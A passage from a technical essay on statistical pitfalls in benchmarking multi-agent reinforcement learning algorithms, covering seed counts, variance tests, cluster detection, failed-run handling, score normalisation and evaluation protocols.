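| 1 | 11.0 | 6.1 |

Exploration also affects both the average and the spread of the curve. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, computed their training measures from episodes played with exploration switched on. Curves measured this way include the effects of MADDPG's added noise and MASAC's random actions. Switching exploration off for MADDPG but letting MAPPO sample its actions would make MADDPG look steadier relative to MAPPO than it is.

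If the band is a confidence interval, its width also depends on the number of runs. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) interprets narrower confidence intervals as lower variance between runs. This is reasonable only if every algorithm has the same number of runs.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for showing variation. Such an interval is designed to contain a given share of all possible runs, such as 90%, and does not shrink to zero as runs are added. It needs a lot of data, though. Without assumptions about the distribution, it takes at least 46 runs to have 95% confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest score contains 90% of all possible runs. With five runs, the confidence is 8%.

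### How little five runs say about spread

Even with normally distributed scores, a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The table shows the 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of the estimate. The last column shows how many times larger one algorithm's estimate has to be than another's for an F test, the standard test for comparing two variances, to find a difference at the 5% level:

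| Runs per algorithm | Interval for the standard deviation | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.6 |

If five runs give a standard deviation of 4 deliveries, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5. When one algorithm has twice the standard deviation of another, a test detects the difference about 21% of the time with five runs per algorithm and more than 80% of the time with 20.

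The F test is also very sensitive to non-normal data, which is common in reinforcement learning. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained an agent with 40 seeds on each of several control tasks. On a walking task, several runs hadn't improved after 500 episodes, and most of those never did. The other runs differed relatively little, so the standard deviation mainly reflected how many runs had failed.

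### Reliable success and uniform failure

A small spread can mean that every run succeeds or that every run fails. Four tasks from Papoudakis and colleagues' results include examples of both. The printed margins can be read as standard deviations, since each comes from five runs:

| Task | MADDPG | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny 4p (warehouse) | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 32.50 ± 9.79 | 49.42 ± 1.22 |
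| corridor (StarCraft) | 5.85 ± 0.58 | 8.97 ± 0.29 | 17.14 ± 4.39 |
| 3s vs 5z (StarCraft) | 5.99 ± 0.58 | 6.68 ± 0.55 | 18.17 ± 4.17 |
| 15x15-4p-5f (foraging) | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |

MADDPG is the most stable algorithm in the warehouse if stability is measured by spread alone, but its teams deliver almost nothing there. MAPPO's spread is 12 times as large, but is only 2.5% of its return.

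Neither MAA2C nor MAPPO is more consistent on all four tasks. MAPPO's spread is about an eighth of MAA2C's in the warehouse, but 15 times MAA2C's on corridor and 25 times MAA2C's on the foraging task. In each case the larger spread is well over 3.1 times the smaller, the threshold for the F test, although the scores may not be normally distributed, as the test assumes.

Chan and colleagues divide their measures by the algorithm's range of performance because variability tends to grow with the return. If we use the mean return as the range, the warehouse spreads become 19% for MADDPG, 30% for MAA2C and 2.5% for MAPPO. MADDPG no longer appears more stable just because it performs poorly, but this method doesn't work when an algorithm learns nothing. In Pshenitsyn and colleagues' robot experiments, for example, MADDPG's success rate was 0.00 with both types of critic, so the calculation would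 divide by zero.

Higher returns can come with either more or less spread. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studies learning from recorded data, found that more successful configurations often varied more between seeds for two algorithms, but varied less for a third on two tasks. Claims about consistency should therefore be reported with the return.

Limits on the score can also hide variation. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent on Mountain Car, where a car loses a point per step until it reaches a hilltop, and capped episodes at 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter caps cut off the worst scores, which made the average look better and the variance much lower.

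### Two clusters in Coopetition-Gym

The mean and standard deviation are particularly misleading when runs fall into separate groups. Pant and Yu suspected that their runs had done so in an environment about a software platform and its developers. When they added three seeds to the original seven runs per algorithm, the returns of MADDPG, MATD3, M3DDPG and LOLA (an independent learner that anticipates how other agents will learn) fell by 59% to 93%.

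These figures can't describe the mean of all ten runs, because adding three runs with returns of zero or more can lower a seven-run mean by at most 30%. They probably compare the added runs alone with the original seven.

Pant and Yu pooled 16 runs per algorithm and saw a group of returns at about 2,500 to 3,400, another at about 42,000 to 117,000, and nothing in between. They checked this impression with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. The test uses the cumulative curve $F_n(x)$, the share of runs with a return of $x$ or less. If the runs form one cluster, this curve gets steeper up to the cluster's peak and then flattens. Two clusters make it steep, flat and steep again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest single-cluster curve $G$:

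$$D = \min_{G}\,\max_x\,\lvert F_n(x) - G(x)\rvert$$

For two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. An even split gives 0.25, and a split of four runs and twelve gives 0.125.

*Z-Dip* (2025) explains that a program can estimate a p-value by drawing many samples of the same size as the data from a uniform distribution and counting how often their dip is at least as large as the observed one. The uniform distribution has no separate clusters, but in large samples it produces bigger dips by chance than other single-cluster distributions do, which makes the test cautious. A low p-value is evidence for two or more clusters.

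| Algorithm | Dip | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 |

The test rejects a single cluster for MADDPG and MATD3, even after correcting for three tests. It doesn't reject one for M3DDPG, but 16 runs may be too few to detect a second cluster. Pant and Yu describe M3DDPG's returns as "high-variance unimodal," but the test result is not evidence that they are unimodal.

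They conclude that MADDPG converges to two different outcomes and that the first seven seeds happened to reach mostly the better one. Two features of the data weaken this conclusion. The 16 runs come from different reward modes, in which the same behaviour can earn different returns. The added runs may also have differed from the original ones in more than seed. In five other environments, 21 M3DDPG runs ended in undefined numbers, all with the three added seeds. This would be extremely improbable if every seed were equally likely to fail. A change in code, settings or training length is more plausible, and it could also have created the two MADDPG outcomes. About 30 new MADDPG runs with one reward mode and fixed settings would be a better test.

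Pant and Yu's rule of testing for clusters before claiming them is still useful. In another environment, they suspected that 30 runs of ISAC, the version of MASAC with local critics, fell into two groups. They dropped that explanation after the dip test gave a p-value of 0.88.

### Runs without a score

Some runs have no final score, as when MADDPG's results became undefined numbers in the Apache environment. The experimenter's treatment of these runs can decide the ranking. Suppose algorithm A scores 30 with three seeds and fails with two, while algorithm B scores 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 with the same seeds:

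| Treatment | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop A's failed runs | 30 | 24 |
| Drop those seeds for both algorithms | 30 | 22 |
| Score failures as 0 | 18 | 24 |
| Report failures separately | 30 in three of five runs | 24 in five of five runs |

*Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024), a review from statistics, explains that if failures are dropped separately for each method, the methods are no longer compared on the same cases. Dropping a case for every method if any method fails on it avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to cases where all methods succeed. The gap between MAPPO and MAA2C could then change merely because MADDPG failed on some seeds.

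Scoring failures as zero makes sense only if zero is a bad score. On the landmark task Spread, all the algorithms have negative returns, so a failed run would score higher than every trained team. The return of a random policy is a safer substitute. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) examines this option and others, including the average of the successful runs. Filling in that average gives the same mean as dropping the failures, but it makes the interval too narrow if the analysis counts the filled-in scores as real runs. The paper notes that many benchmark studies don't report how they handled failed runs.

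The timing of a failure also matters. Pant and Yu's 14 failed MASAC runs broke down, on average, 83% of the way through training. Before that, their returns were 5.3 times those of the stable runs, although part of this gap may come from differences in scale between environments. A user who had saved earlier checkpoints might still have a good team from a run that counts as a failure.

Pant and Yu set a rule in advance for reporting such cases. In their tables, × marks an undefined result and † marks a run that would have taken too long to finish. The caption explains both symbols, and neither kind of run silently enters an average. This is better than unexplained deletion, but excluding × results can still distort comparisons, because averages are comparable only over the same environments. ISAC's mean return over the five collective-action environments is about 1.27 million. Without Apache,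 which has by far the largest returns, it would be about 206,000. An algorithm that failed only on Apache would therefore look about six times worse than ISAC even if it matched ISAC everywhere else.

Pant and Yu also record the share of each run's training returns that are finite numbers. This is more informative than their software's completion status, which was "success" for every run, including those that ended in undefined numbers. But a run can have a share of 100% even if its agents learned nothing.

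### Measures of reliability

*SPIRE* (2024), which trains robot arms, shows how much the choice of measure matters. On a coffee-making task, four of its five runs reached a success rate of 100% and the other reached 40%:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best run | 100% |
| Mean | 88% |
| Standard deviation | 26.8 points |
| Interquartile mean | 100% |
| Interquartile range | 0 points |
| Mean of the worst fifth of runs | 40% |
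| Runs with at least 90% success | 4 of 5 |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Like the interquartile mean, it leaves out the failed run. Patterson and colleagues object to discarding such runs because rare failures are part of how the algorithm behaves.

The share of runs above a threshold suits results that fall into separate clusters, provided the experimenter chooses the threshold before seeing them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 by default and also reports the share above 0.5. If four of five runs succeed, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 38% to 96%. *SPIRE* likewise says that five seeds are too few to estimate the chance of such failures.

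The average of the worst runs, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), also shows how bad the failures are. For a share $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le q_\alpha]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score that marks off the lowest share $\alpha$ of runs. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this is the single worst of five runs, or the mean of the worst four of 20.

Chan and colleagues combine CVaR with the interquartile range to measure reliability at three levels:

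| Level | Typical variation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Interquartile range of changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes and of drawdown |
| Across runs | Interquartile range after smoothing each run | CVaR of final returns |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |

Drawdown is the fall from the highest return so far. If a run's successive returns are 10, 16, 14, 8 and 18, its largest single drop is 6 and its largest drawdown is 8. Drawdown depends on how often the experimenter evaluates, so every algorithm needs the same evaluation interval. EPyMARL's schedule would make this comparison unfair because its intervals are ten times longer for on-policy algorithms.

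An algorithm can be reliable during training but unreliable afterwards. Chan and colleagues compared five single-agent algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. Soft actor-critic and TD3, the parents of MASAC and MATD3, had the best median returns. Soft actor-critic was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but both were relatively unreliable once training had ended and the policies were fixed. It is an open question whether this carries over to their multi-agent versions.

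The right measure also depends on how many times the user can train. If an algorithm succeeds in 60% of runs, a warehouse operator who trains three teams in a simulator and keeps the best has a 94% chance of getting a good team. A user who can do only one training run on physical robots has a 60% chance, and might prefer an algorithm with a lower best score and fewer failures.

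## Choosing tasks, combining scores and the standard protocol

A confidence interval or statistical test usually compares algorithms on one task. To claim that MAPPO is better than MADDPG in general, an experimenter needs several tasks and a rule for combining their scores. Changing the tasks or the rule can change which algorithm ranks higher, even if every training run stays the same.

### Six maps out of fourteen

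Gorsane and colleagues demonstrated this with data from the original 2019 StarCraft experiments, which cover IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps, with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, their reanalysis supported the original conclusion that QMIX performed best and needed the fewest environment steps to learn. When they kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX no longer performed better than VDN, and VDN needed fewer steps to learn.

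A paper with these six maps would have looked normal. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) lists how many maps earlier StarCraft papers used, ranging from four to eleven, with six for QMIX. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, so an author who chooses after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a set that favours the new method.

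A map can also fail to distinguish the algorithms. Hu and colleagues' untuned QMIX won no battles on Corridor or 6h vs 8z, two of the six maps. If VDN also wins none there, a third of the set can't show which algorithm is better.

Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each environment to specify a compulsory minimum set of tasks. Singh and colleagues point out that a hand-picked set reflects the designers' biases, and that it can be hard to tell which maps matter until researchers have overfitted to them. If no official set exists, an experimenter can still name the tasks before training starts.

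### Maps that a team can memorise

A policy overfits if it learns a fixed sequence of moves that works only on its training map. A whole field can also overfit if researchers keep adjusting algorithms until those algorithms do well on the same few maps. By 2021, the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of the 14 most popular StarCraft maps.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested for memorisation directly. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that could observe only their own identifier and the number of steps since the battle began. Such agents can't react to anything, so they can win only by replaying a sequence of actions. The MAPPO agents trained this way did as well as normal ones on four maps, including 3s5z, on which Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their StarCraft settings. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good policy this way on every map except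 corridor, 6h vs 8z, 5m vs 6m and 3s5z vs 3s6z.

SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random for every battle, which makes memorisation useless. It also gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2, whereas the old version used the same ranges for all units. Agents without observations failed on every new map.

The algorithms also compared differently on the new maps. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, clearly so on two maps, while MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. These results come from three seeds per algorithm. Training lasted 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving at the end on several maps, so longer training might have changed the ranking.

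Random battles don't necessarily make a centralised critic more useful, because teammates can still see most of what matters. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards. They also had to remove the action mask, since a mask that allows an attack reveals that the enemy is in range. When the other agents could never see that enemy, both QMIX and MAPPO struggled.

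Random maps address memorisation by policies, but researchers can still overfit their algorithms to SMACv2, which draws its training and test battles from the same distribution. Gorsane and colleagues describe a stricter design in which researchers tune algorithms on one sample of environments and test them on another. They also note that randomly generated tasks can make small improvements harder to measure.

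Later benchmarks changed the opponents. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed them, while *StarCraft+* (2025) replaced the game's built-in opponent with teams trained by other algorithms. A win rate against a trained team depends on how good that team is, so results from different pairings aren't directly comparable. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible, since a flaw in one can affect all of its maps.

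### From returns to one number

Returns from different tasks have different scales. A good warehouse team may make 50 deliveries, while a perfect foraging team scores 1, so an average of the raw returns would mostly reflect the warehouse task.

Here are invented returns for the four algorithms on four tasks, with only two runs each to keep the arithmetic short:

| Task | MADDPG | MASAC | MAA2C | MAPPO |
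|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30, 20 | 50, 40 |
| StarCraft | 10, 12 | 18, 18 | 16, 16 | 20, 19 |
| Foraging | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.65 |
| Spread | −180, −160 | −130, −140 | −140, −140 | −145, −150 |

Min-max normalisation gives the worst return on each task a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \min(G_t)}{\max(G_t) - \min(G_t)}$$

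Here $G_t$ is the set of all algorithms' returns on task $t$. On Spread, the worst return is −180 and the best is −130, so MAPPO's −145 becomes 35/50, or 0.7. The full table becomes:

| Task | MADDPG | MASAC | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.8 |
| StarCraft | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| Foraging | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3 |
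| Spread | 0.0, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |

There are several ways to summarise each algorithm's eight scores. The usual median averages the runs on each task, then takes the median of these averages. The interquartile mean (IQM) instead pools all eight scores and averages the middle four.

| Summary | MADDPG | MASAC | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
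| Median of task averages | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| IQM | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

MAPPO has the highest mean, but MASAC has the highest median and IQM. The average probability of improvement, which ignores the size of each win, is exactly 0.50 for every pair among MASAC, MAA2C and MAPPO.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the IQM because a few extreme scores can dominate the mean, and the median is imprecise with few runs. In its experiments on 26 Atari games, it took about 50 to 100 runs to get a reasonably narrow confidence interval for the median. Complete failure on almost half the tasks can also leave the median unchanged.

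But the IQM can leave out failures too. MASAC never delivers a shelf in the invented data, and the IQM discards both of its zeros. Its IQM would still be 0.80 if it had scored 0.8 on both warehouse runs. In a benchmark of ten tasks, an algorithm could fail completely on two without any of those scores being included in its IQM.

A performance profile makes such failures visible. For each threshold $\tau$, it shows the share of all runs that score above it, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task:

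$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

| Threshold | MADDPG | MASAC | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 13% | 25% |

MASAC's profile starts at 75% because a quarter of its runs learned nothing. The area under a profile equals the mean score. If one algorithm's profile is at least as high as another's at every threshold, and higher at some, its mean is higher and its IQM is at least as high. MAPPO has this advantage over MADDPG, but the profiles of the other three algorithms cross.

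### What the bootstrap leaves out

The stratified bootstrap puts an interval around these summaries by resampling the runs separately within each task. For MAPPO's IQM of 0.75, the possible draws give a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.83. MASAC's interval has zero width because every draw gives 0.80. Two runs are clearly too few, but pooling tasks helps with small samples. In the Atari experiments, the method gave good intervals with ten runs per game.

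This interval describes how results might vary with new seeds on the same tasks. It doesn't cover the choice of tasks, which is why Gorsane and colleagues could use these methods on both sets of StarCraft maps and reach different conclusions.

EPyMARL's results show how large this missing uncertainty can be. If we normalise the peak returns of MADDPG, MAA2C and MAPPO on the 19 tasks outside the matrix games, MAPPO averages 0.89 and MAA2C 0.80. Each has nine wins, but MAPPO's are larger. The difference varies so much between tasks that the 95% t interval for MAPPO's mean lead of 0.09 would run from −0.11 to 0.29 if the tasks were a random sample. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because tasks from the same benchmark resemble each other.

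The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Seven of the 19 tasks are foraging tasks, where MAA2C does well, and only three are warehouse tasks. Giving each of the four benchmarks equal weight increases MAPPO's lead to 0.15.

### How a weak algorithm changes the order

Min-max scores depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Take three of EPyMARL's tasks, chosen here because they show the effect clearly:

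| Task | COMA | MADDPG | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −204.31 | −141.70 | −129.90 | −133.54 |
| Foraging, 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Warehouse, Small 4p | 0.16 | 0.18 | 10.30 | 27.00 |
| Average score without COMA | – | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Average score with COMA | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Without COMA, MADDPG has the lowest return on every task, so it scores 0, and MAPPO scores 0.69 on Spread. Adding COMA, which does far worse on Spread, makes the gap between MAPPO and MAA2C small relative to the range of returns and raises MAPPO's score to 0.95. On foraging, MAPPO's score rises from 0.50 to 0.73. MAA2C's scores barely rise because it already had the top score on both tasks. MAPPO therefore overtakes MAA2C overall, although neither algorithm's returns have changed.

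Across all 19 tasks, adding COMA only increases MAPPO's lead from 0.09 to 0.12. The effect can be more extreme with fewer algorithms. If a comparison includes only MAA2C and MAPPO and normalises their mean returns, the winner of each task gets 1 and the loser gets 0. MAA2C's win by 990.83 to 990.71 in Pistonball then counts as much as its win by 487.80 to 0.30 in Overcooked.

Fixed reference points keep each algorithm's score independent of the others. An experimenter can assign 0 to a random policy's return and 1 to the highest possible return, where it is known. Foraging has a maximum return of 1, and win rates already lie between 0 and 1. The warehouse has no known maximum, but any fixed target, such as 50 deliveries, can replace it.

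### The protocol and its defaults

Gorsane and colleagues combined their recommendations into a standard protocol for cooperative multi-agent learning:

| Part | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps off-policy, 20 million on-policy |
| Training runs | 10 per algorithm and task |
| Evaluation during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final evaluation | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training |
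| Measures | Return, plus the environment's own measure, such as win rate |
| Results for each task | Mean return at every evaluation, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Results for each environment | Normalised final returns, summarised by the IQM and optimality gap with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals, plus probability of improvement and performance profiles |
| Publication | All settings, code details and computing requirements, plots and tables for every task, ablations, code and raw data |

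They also recommend using more than one environment, adding the best published method of the same type as a baseline, and tuning all baselines with the same computing budget.

Most of the numbers come from existing practice. The surveyed papers most often used 2 million steps and 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps. The longer budget for on-policy algorithms follows Papoudakis and colleagues.

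The optimality gap is a redundant part of the protocol. It is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1. Min-max scores never exceed 1, so with this target the gap is 1 minus the mean.

### Four hundred runs

Comparing the four algorithms on ten tasks, with ten runs per algorithm on each task, requires 400 training runs. The 200 runs of MADDPG and MASAC combined use 400 million environment steps, and the 200 runs of MAA2C and MAPPO combined use 4 billion. The evaluations during training add about 14 million episodes.

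EPyMARL's experiments give a rough idea of the compute needed. They covered nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five seeds and both shared and separate weights, for a total of 2,250 runs. These took 138,916 CPU hours, or about 62 hours per run. At that rate, 400 runs would take about 25,000 CPU hours, or about 16 days on a 64-core machine. The protocol's more frequent evaluations would add to this.

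Pant and Yu spent about $10,500 on their experiments, including $250 for the learning-rate test. They count 25,708 runs in the main study, but 16 algorithms, 20 environments, three rewards and seven seeds account for only 6,720. Many of the others are probably evaluations of the suite's fixed reference policies, which need no training. Dividing the main study's cost by 6,720 gives about $1.50 per training run, so 400 runs would cost about $600.

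That figure applies to small simulated environments in which each agent's action is a single number. Even in these environments, running time varies widely. MASAC took 16.1 hours for a million steps in the Apache environment, so the protocol's ten runs of 2 million steps would take 322 hours for one algorithm on one task.

These estimates exclude tuning. If the ten tasks come from four benchmarks, and the experimenter tries 20 configurations of each of the four algorithms with three seeds on one task per benchmark, tuning takes another 960 runs. An experimenter who has the compute for only 400 runs in total has to cut the number of tasks, seeds or configurations.

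### One default for every task

The main argument for a shared default is that it makes papers comparable and leaves authors fewer choices to make after seeing their results. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that a single protocol is unlikely to fit all research and that suitable values depend on the environment.

Training length is the clearest example. They argue that longer training isn't always justified, but they illustrate this with the StarCraft map 2s3z, an easy map that agents can win from memory. Harder tasks can need much more training. Papoudakis and colleagues doubled these budgets in the warehouse, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used 100 million steps in two Overcooked kitchens.

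Min-max normalisation also works against the protocol's purpose. Two papers can follow the protocol exactly and still report different scores for the same MAPPO runs because they compared MAPPO with different algorithms. Releasing the raw data solves this, and the raw data is more useful for later comparisons than any of the summary scores because readers can normalise the returns again with common reference points.

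Recent papers follow parts of the protocol. Bettini and colleagues built its reporting tools into BenchMARL in 2023 but used only three seeds in their own experiments. *StarCraft+* uses 32 evaluation episodes but only five runs, and reports median win rates, following the older StarCraft convention. *GARDEN* (2026), which studies automatic reward design, trains ten runs per condition with the same seeds for every reward, but reports standard errors instead of 95% intervals.

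Some papers use more runs than recommended and make each run shorter. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses 25 paired seeds per task, with 750,000 to 1 million steps per run. When the differences between similar algorithms are small, this may be a better use of the same computing time, provided the runs are long enough for the agents to learn the task.

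These papers are only examples, so they don't show how common each practice is, but they suggest that researchers choose the number of runs according to what their simulator allows. A comparison that follows the full protocol can still be unfair, because the protocol doesn't specify the critic's inputs, the reward scale or the number of tuning trials.

### Equal returns, different teamwork

Even a well-designed comparison of returns doesn't show how the agents work together. Cardei and colleagues measured this in their job-allocation testbed. When several agents choose the same job there, the closest one gets it and the others stay idle for a step.

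One study made 276 pairwise comparisons of algorithms across nine versions of a testbed. The algorithms included MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C, but not MADDPG or MASAC. In 121 comparisons, the mean returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of these 121, one algorithm's agents were forced to stay idle at least twice as often as the other's.

The ratios may exaggerate some of the differences, because doubling a very low rate has little practical effect. The testbed's return is also not very sensitive, since 244 of the 276 comparisons were within 3%. But the main finding also holds in foraging. In a two-agent task, MAPPO scored 0.984 and IQL 0.994, yet IQL's agents had 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it 16% faster. This difference would matter to an operator whose robots wear out with each failed attempt.

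Measures of coordination can mislead when reported without the return. On the warehouse task Small 4p, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, with a cancelled-movement rate of 0.0016, compared with 0.0227 for IPPO. But MAPPO's team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode while IPPO's made 2.71, so the low rate is probably due to how little MAPPO's robots did.

These warehouse results also conflict with EPyMARL's. Papoudakis and colleagues reported returns of 27.00 for MAPPO and 19.78 for IPPO on a task with the same name, after the same 40 million steps. Differences in settings, code or warehouse version could explain the gap. Sharing a task name and training length wasn't enough to make the two studies comparable.

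Return also can't show why a team failed. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by incompatible choices from those caused by one agent acting badly. The method searches for starting situations in which the agents' estimates of future return disagree, since agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same return. It needs a separate action-value estimate for each agent, so it works for IQL but not for MAPPO or for algorithms with one joint critic.

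Cross-play tests whether agents from separate training runs can work together. Two teams may each do well on their own but follow incompatible conventions, such as one passing on the left and the other on the right. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), cross-play scores tended to form several clusters, so an experiment with few seeds could easily miss one. Cross-play matters if a warehouse operator wants to replace one robot with another from a different training run. If the team always trains and works together, return and the rate of blocked movements are more relevant.
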